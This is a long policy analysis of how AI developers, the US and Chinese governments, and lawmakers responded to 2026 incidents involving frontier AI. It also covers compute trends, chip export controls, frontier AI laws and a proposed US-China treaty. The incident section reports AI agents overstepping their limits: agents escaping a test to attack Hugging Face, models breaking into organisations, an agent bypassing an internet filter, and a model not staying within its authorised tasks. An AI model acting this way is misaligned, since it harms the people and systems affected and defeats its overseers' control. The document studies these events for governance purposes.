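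Counts of developers leave out people who alter open-weight models and companies that build on other companies' models. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has announced Fugu Ultra, a system that coordinates several models, and claims that it performs about as well as Anthropic's best model. If the claim is right, a company can match frontier models on some tasks without training one, and a count based on computing power would leave that company out.

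### What keeps the frontier small

The largest training runs keep getting more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 24 times as many operations as training GPT-4. Kembery reports that a run with ten times GPT-4's computing power might cost billions of dollars, and that one with a hundred times would need as much electricity as the Hoover Dam supplies. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment. Few organisations can raise sums like these, so the group at the frontier can stay small or shrink even as more organisations become able to match the previous year's frontier.

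Chips are the main point of control over who can build the most advanced AI. Kembery quotes a study that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", partly because large data centres are hard to hide. As a given level of ability gets cheaper to reach, the training run needs fewer chips and attracts less attention, so chip controls become less effective at that level. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, controlling chips delays the increase in the number of actors who can reach it but does not prevent it.

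Financial pressure may reduce the number of open-weight developers sooner than limited access to chips does. These developers spend heavily on training and then give their models away. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025 that many of them lacked a clear way to earn the money back. Nvidia can treat its open models as advertising for its chips, and Alibaba and Google can use theirs to attract cloud customers. RedMonk thinks start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are in a much harder position, and suggests that this may be one reason some developers have stopped publishing weights.

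China's government offsets part of this pressure. It sees open-weight models as a way to reach its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and it supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through channels that include a state fund of about $8 billion. The number of developers near the frontier therefore depends partly on how long the government is willing to fund these companies.

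## What AI developers and governments did after the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI systems at several of these developers went beyond their instructions and caused accidents. The accidents did little damage but alarmed people across the industry, and the response to them is the first real evidence of how AI developers react to a scare. The test is whether both the developers involved and those that only watched changed their practices permanently.

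### The incidents

The accidents involved *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing software or searching for security flaws. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing open-source models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

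At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests, some of them as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The New York Times also found that Anthropic's agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during company tests between May and August (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

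Incidents at Google, Meta and xAI are less well documented. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry. If so, some of the apparent bystanders had warnings of their own, and comparing them with OpenAI and Anthropic does not clearly show whether firms learn from each other's incidents.

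### What each developer did

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. In August it paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to another company's chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A successor, GPT-6.2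 Astra, was on the market by 19 November, according to Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, *AI #195*.

Anthropic halted security tests with outside partners and paused its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In November it postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow. Anthropic also began training sensitive models on isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws. Smaller experiments continued and will make up for some of the delay.

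| Developer | Accident | Who disclosed it | Change of practice | Duration | Later accident | Signed White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Paused training, withheld a model, admitted outside evaluators | Two weeks in August; again from September | Yes, 20 September | Yes |
| Anthropic | Three break-ins, from April | Anthropic | Stopped some tests and training, admitted outside evaluators, delayed its next model | Several weeks in summer; at least six more from November | More cases came to light, not clearly new ones | Yes |
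| Google | Few public details | | No pause announced | | | Yes |
| Meta | Few public details | | Delayed a model | Unclear | | Yes |
| xAI | Few public details | | No pause announced | | | Yes |
| Mistral | None known | | None known | | | No |
| Xiaomi | None known | | None known | | | No |

Both developers with well-documented accidents changed their behavior, at least for a while. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is a better sign of learning than its two-week stop, because it meant giving up a nearly ready product.

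The changes held only partly. OpenAI had another accident less than a month after it restarted its largest training run. It responded more broadly than it had to the attack on Hugging Face, although this accident was much less serious, so the company may have become quicker to stop. Anthropic's case is harder to judge. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident there in September, and the visa applications became public in October, but the visa tests had ended by August and may reflect its old practices more than its new ones.

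*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided to hold its next generation of models to a higher standard of safety and security than it could meet at the time. He says the delay was not a response to an incident. The summer's accidents may have changed the company's standards, so that it would slow down without a new one, or they may have had little to do with the decision. Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down, the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build better AI, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

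Firms without a well-documented accident changed less. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord. Other firms kept releasing models. Xiaomi published the weights of its MiMo-V2.6 models in September, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026), and Moonshot and Mistral published weights in November.

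Of the seven developers known to be near the frontier in May, the four American ones signed the accord and the three Chinese ones did not. The lessons of the summer therefore seem to have spread mainly within one country, as the lessons of Three Mile Island did at first. The developers that carried on may have judged, perhaps correctly, that their own models could not yet do what OpenAI's agents had done.

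### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Before the accidents, many developers had published safety frameworks describing the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. The frameworks are broadly similar, but several have clauses that loosen a developer's commitments if its rivals are less careful.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under Google's framework, the company's adoption of the precautions may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework reserves its highest category of risk for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that adds nothing to what others already offer would not qualify. Anthropic once promised in its framework to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate.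 The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that promise for cases where the company has no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Each clause is reasonable for a single company, since one firm's precautions achieve less if a rival releases the same dangerous ability without them. Together, however, the clauses mean that one careless frontier developer could give the others formal grounds to relax their precautions, even if all the others had taken the accidents seriously.

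The frameworks also did little to ensure that others heard about accidents. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in September that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents and was not the only one without such a policy, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI says it is writing one. Mistral has gone further in principle, because in 2025 it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to regulators. Meta refused to sign it.

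### Calls for everyone to slow down

In July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, did not ask for a slowdown itself. They were concerned that AI might soon do AI research and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. The letter does not mention the attack on Hugging Face, so it is better evidence of foresight than of learning from an accident.

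AI development had already slowed a little by August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a caution flag in a motor race, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. But he noted that the companies had no formal agreement like the ban on overtaking, which makes drivers willing to slow down.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit *embedded evaluators*, outside inspectors with the same kind of access as employees, who would check whether the company kept its safety promises and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting the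 evaluators whatever its rivals did. He also appealed directly for shared learning, arguing that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed within a day with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead hold back new abilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

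Agreeing that everyone should slow down commits a company to very little. Evaluators were the only one of Amodei's proposals that a company could adopt by itself, and the one that made progress. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic had evaluators at work by the end of November. OpenAI announced its own arrangement that month. Mowshowitz called its evaluators "somewhat embedded", and later, in *AI #197*, credited the company only with allowing evaluators in at least some form. OpenAI also published figures on how well its successive models predict text, and invited other developers to do the same so that outsiders could measure the pace of progress.

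Evaluators can make a promise to slow down easier to verify, but no company has made one. Martin describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

On 30 November the companies' leaders again pressed for action. Amodei called for a law with five elements, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios column. The column also reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies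 could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, each company agreed to four layers of protection: controls to keep its models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by a committee of its board.

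President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Crowell & Moring notes that in June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently in response to the hacking ability of new models. The firm thinks the accord went in the opposite direction, towards letting companies police themselves. If so, the American government relied on the companies more after the summer's accidents than before them.

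US officials followed up on the accord on 3 December, when they met the signatories and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first review by a board committee by the same date. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to the Brazilian news report *EUA* (Folha de Pernambuco, 2026). These steps are modest but specific enough for outsiders to notice if a company misses them.

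The government may yet require more. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to write a report. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group will consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Clayton cited the visa applications in arguing for better reporting, and said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems.

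This is the clearest case so far of one developer's accident leading towards a rule for all American developers. Reporting requirements would not slow any developer down, but they would give other firms the kind of warning that TWA's pilots never received from United. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force may also let the companies set up their own standards body. It would resemble the nuclear utilities' INPO, but would have no regulator like the NRC behind it.

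Legislators have moved more slowly than the companies. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California published proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories, and Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Neither the proposals nor the bill has become law. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects that Amodei's plan would burden small firms with costs that large ones can easily absorb.

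### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments, which have authority over nearly all the leading developers, rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's first essay. Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said that America could not pause because China would not, according to Axios. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the Americans of "fearmongering".

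Chinese officials had reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wanted to slow down but also to keep advanced chips from China and protect the American lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which described the plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The Soviet Union suspected much the same of the Baruch Plan in 1946.

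The United States and China agreed to talk despite tensions over AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the presidents' next meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would cover preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. After the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

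An incident channel is the AI equivalent of the hotline that followed the Cuban crisis, and it requires about as little of both sides. The two governments agreed to build one only ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas the hotline agreement came eight months after the crisis. But on the same trip Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Like the superpowers in 1963, the two governments have found it easier to set up a way to warn each other than to accept limits on themselves.

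Some specialists think no American measure can succeed without China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's proposals but argues that making advanced AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland would pause American development as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

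### Commercial motives

Sceptics suspect that the companies had business reasons for sounding worried. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, and Amodei published his second essay eleven days later. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of calling for regulation in public while paying lobbyists to fight it. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

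Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post, makes the best case for skepticism about the six-week delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. The company had already told investors in October that it was postponing a new model by more than a month, so the news in November was partly old. It also released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November. The blogger accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in its filing to investors would carry legal risk, but says the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

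Commercial motives don't explain everything, though. Shares in AI companies fell after the September calls for a slowdown, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own listing, according to Martin. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI sales. The nuclear utilities that founded INPO were also protecting their business, and their plants still became more reliable. But a company that slows down to protect its reputation is likely to speed up again when caution no longer helps its business.

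Amodei argues that commercial pressure can also spread good practice. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. Altman's promise on evaluators fits this account, since OpenAI copied a demanding commitment from its closest rival within hours. That is the best evidence from 2026 that developers can learn from one another. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that stays in front to set an example also encourages others to race. The pressure Amodei describes also comes from recruits who could have gone to OpenAI or Google, and it may have little effect on a developer in Hangzhou.

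### How much a few months can show

Early December 2026 was as long after the attack on Hugging Face as March 1963 was after the Cuban crisis, and by March 1963 the superpowers had not yet agreed on the hotline or the test ban. Aviation's shared reporting system began more than a year after the crash that prompted it. The absence of a new law by December is therefore weak evidence that governments will not act. The developers' changes are too recent to show that they will last.

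The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face was also less frightening than the prospect of nuclear war. Amodei worried that people would dismiss the incident because nobody was hurt. A larger accident might produce lasting change even if small ones produce only short pauses, but the responses so far give no way to estimate how much larger it would have to be, or whether it would persuade the developers in China and Europe that mostly carried on after this one.

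Open-weight models may meanwhile catch up in hacking with July's best released models. If the lag that the British AI Security Institute measured holds, anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as those at some point between November 2026 and February 2027. Clayton's report is due in the same period. Open-weight models would lag further behind unreleased models, which companies test before release.

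## Proposals to make restraint depend on fewer actors

Most Chinese and European developers carried on after the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and another accident elsewhere may not change their minds. Several proposals would make their agreement less necessary. These rely on trailing developers' dependence on the leaders, the supply of chips, law, an agreement between Washington and Beijing, or defences that limit the damage one careless developer can do.

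### Slowing the leaders to slow the followers

An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that Chinese developers would slow down if American companies did, because much of their speed comes from following those companies. They distil American models, buy training material months later at a fraction of the price the leaders paid, and use methods that the leaders have already shown to work. American opponents of a slowdown usually assume instead that Chinese developers would keep their present speed and take the lead.

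The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, calculated from past trends that this advantage should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. It then used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that copying closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

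ChinaTalk considers, among other options, having the American government slow AI development by limiting what its companies put into it, such as computing power or the use of AI to do AI research. The companies would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in AI ability takes several times more computing power than the last.

The same figures allow a rough check. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, each doubling gives a little over three months. American companies that gave up half their computing power would keep an eightfold advantage, which gives a lead of nearly ten months before copying. Copying would shorten that lead to about five months if it still cut it in half, or to about three if it still removed the full 6.5 months. If the companies gave up three-quarters, their lead would be about three months in the first case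 and none in the second.

Companies could instead keep building at full speed but hold each new model for longer before release. If learning from released models saves Chinese developers six months, an extra six-month delay would deny them about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap would stay the same or widen. But this would do little about loss of control, since the most capable systems would still exist inside the companies and could escape during testing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

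#### How much the followers depend on the leaders

These conclusions depend heavily on how much distillation matters, and specialists disagree about that. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), written by someone at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils other models, argues that developers mostly use copied answers to get a model started, and that the big gains come later, when the model practises on tasks whose results a program can check. It also argues that Chinese companies copy because it is cheaper than paying experts, and that they could hire Chinese experts if they had to. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examines Anthropic's claims about what three Chinese developers did with its Claude models and judges the effect "very mixed".

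Events in the autumn of 2026 came closer to testing ChinaTalk's view. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking users who seemed to be harvesting answers. Z.ai then missed its November date for GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that a person familiar with the matter told Reuters the safeguards were partly responsible. This supports ChinaTalk's view, although the evidence comes from one unnamed source. That week, Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, a much smaller model that it claims performs as well as models three or four times its size.

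Safeguards cannot entirely stop followers from reproducing the leaders' advances. A model that writes software sends commands to the customer's machine, where they can be recorded. Ideas also spread without anyone copying a model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. If American companies made fewer such advances, followers would have fewer to reproduce.

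But followers who slow down still make progress. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. ChinaTalk's argument suggests that catching up would take longer but would still happen.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer. She thinks mistaken beliefs about China's advantages in talent, electricity and data influence them more than measured gaps do, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent reason to put off slowing down. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* partly answers this concern by arguing that a domestic slowdown would also slow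 China, because Chinese developers would have less capable models to learn from. A government could start with a slowdown much shorter than its lead and watch whether the gap narrowed.

This approach requires restraint only from the American frontier companies, but they would have to slow down together. In Gan's model, a lab that cut its research alone achieved about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

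### Chips as a choke point

Control of plutonium and enriched uranium restrained many governments that had drawn no lesson from a crisis. The United States has tried since 2022 to do something similar by restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded by buying permitted chips, smuggling restricted ones and renting others. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Customers can use a chip remotely from another country, which they cannot do with enriched uranium.

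Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required suppliers to get a licence before providing chips to any foreign data centre that rents Chinese companies more computing power than a small cluster, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what its developers can use to train their most advanced models. Each tenth of the rented chips that the rule actually cuts off would delay China's computing power for advanced training by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so cutting off half would delay it by five or six months.

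The delay in ability could be shorter than this delay in computing power because of distillation and stolen weights. Exemptions and smuggling could shorten it further. The rule exempts chips that a company uses only to recommend things such as videos to users. Most of the rented chips are in the Malaysian state of Johor, and the company that owns the two largest data centres there earns 69% of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Officials could read the exemption narrowly or very broadly.

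Early signs suggest that the rule matters. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all foreign computing power. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely most on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

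#### Why chips are a weaker choke point than uranium

A bomb physically requires a minimum amount of plutonium, but the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. If it falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 40 in five years. Controls on large clusters would miss that run unless regulators kept lowering the threshold until they were monitoring small businesses.

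Smugglers and careless suppliers can also move chips on a scale that would be unthinkable for bomb material. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim describes how the chipmaker TSMC unknowingly made about three million chip components for Huawei through an intermediary. He estimates that together they match about a million H100s, nearly as much as all the computing power China now rents. Heim also points out that controls restrict a whole industry more than they restrict any one project, so a country with few chips can still build one excellent model. That is a serious weakness if a single model is enough to cause a disaster. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, but on Epoch AI's index every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

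Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which would eventually remove the choke point. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something unavailable elsewhere. They argue that AI export controls buy time and give rivals a reason to find substitutes. Tencent and Alibaba executives have told investors that Chinese developers will increasingly depend on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

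The best reply is that China wanted its own chips anyway. When the United States approved sales of one of Nvidia's top chips in January 2026, Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying it, to protect its own industry. Replacing American chips is also slow. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese-made memory. Enforcement has worked in some places. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

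Chip controls can keep some developers from building frontier models, but they do not restrain the companies that have the chips. An American company with a longer lead could use it to work on safety or to develop AI even faster.

### Laws that bind developers who have not learned

A law can require precautions from a developer that sees no need for them. The closest precedents are aviation's airworthiness directives and bans on unsafe carriers. The main laws on frontier AI require much less. Developers must test their models, publish safety plans and report accidents, but the laws don't require a licence or limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

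| Law | Developers it covers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Smaller models, unless the European Commission designates them; most models that a company uses only internally |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Smaller training runs; start-ups, for the heaviest duties |
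| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies as in California | Much the same, plus universities doing academic research |

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the EU law raises the minimum standard for everyone it covers at once by requiring them to evaluate models, reduce their risks and report incidents, so no company has to fear that its rivals will skip those steps.

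All three thresholds are higher than Epoch AI's May estimates of the largest training runs by Moonshot and Z.ai, although both companies were close to the frontier. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt a developer from the EU's strictest duties. But the Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who alters a published model as its new provider only if the changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than it takes to remove a model's safeguards.

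Enforcing rules against foreign developers is harder than writing rules that cover them. The EU's rules apply to a company in Hangzhou that offers its model in Europe, and the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. If the company has no European customers or assets, it can ignore the fine, and Europeans can still download the model.

Governments have power over intermediaries. Most people get open-weight models from a hosting site or run them on a cloud service, and regulators could order those businesses to remove a dangerous model. This would not reach copies already downloaded, but it would make the model harder to find and, if it needs a lot of computing power, harder to run. Regulating these businesses works much better before a model is released than after.

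Another common objection is that such laws would help China overtake the countries that obey them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, because testing costs little compared with training. The estimate is informal but plausible for laws about testing and reporting. A law that limited the speed of AI development would have a larger effect.

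### An agreement between two governments

If the American and Chinese governments each answered for the developers under their authority, only two actors would have to learn.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted such an agreement. The institute is a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to lead to human extinction. The agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers could show that building it was safe, which might take decades. The United States and China would run it through an executive council, which other powerful states could join. Because the council would be small, few governments would have to approve a change, which would avoid some of the deadlock that comes with requiring unanimity.

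The draft sets its limits by the number of operations used in training.

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a new model. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B both took more than that.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the coalition must approve and monitor the training.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better methods would let developers do more with the permitted computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for that research, few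 enough to check through interviews and whistleblowers.

The draft first offers states that stay out inducements such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It then provides for export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, economic sanctions and visa bans. If a state still worked towards superintelligence, members could take further steps to disrupt the project. These provisions are essential to the plan because Scher and colleagues think an agreement limited to the United States and China would lose its effect within a couple of years, when the next closest country caught up.

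The closest precedent for this agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the two superpowers drafted together and most other states then joined. That treaty let both superpowers keep their arsenals, but this agreement would stop the most valuable work of both sponsors' leading companies. The record of American and Soviet arms control suggests that rivals find this kind of promise hardest to keep.

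Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government currently wants such an agreement. They propose starting with measures to build trust and make development more transparent, then adding limits as political support grows. Others have similar aims. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has called for a negotiated freeze with China.

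Verification is a deeper problem. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance with special hardware or watermarks. This would reduce the danger of miscalculation in war but would not limit how capable AI became.

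Scher and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by controlling the scale of training, whatever its purpose, which is feasible because the chips are numerous and expensive enough to count. They concede that inspections could still leak secrets, and they warn that delay makes the plan harder because more chips spread and methods improve. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, the coalition would have to monitor other uses of chips as well as training.

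Threats against outsiders are also dangerous. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. A false report of a secret project could therefore lead to a sabotage campaign or an air strike.

Sources disagree on whether chip controls make a deal more likely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American pressure on China undermines any global framework for AI safety, while Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that China is more likely to cooperate if the United States is comfortably ahead. The nuclear precedent slightly favours the first view, because the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when the United States had a monopoly and agreed to real limits only once it had a comparable arsenal. Noahpinion may still be right about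 the few years in which China cannot make enough of its own chips.

### Defences that tolerate some failures

Society could also accept that some developers will never learn, and prepare for the consequences. If thirty developers each have a 95% chance of learning restraint, and any failure leads to catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 21%. Defences that independently stopped nine in ten failures from becoming catastrophes would raise that chance to 86%, about the same as cutting the number of developers to three.

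Horowitz and Kahn argue against the non-proliferation model because, if slightly older open-weight models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, no small group of companies controls the uses that matter. They would rather improve the institutions that already govern those uses, following examples such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which make widely available technologies safer without trying to keep them scarce. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that American agencies spend more on resilience to cyberattacks and biological threats, and on better ways to monitor computing power.

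In software security, for example, developers could give their newest models to the people who maintain important software before releasing them to anyone else, so that maintainers could find and repair flaws first. They would have the months before open-weight models match these models to do this work. However, the experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's published fixes into attacks showed that a repair protects only those who install it.

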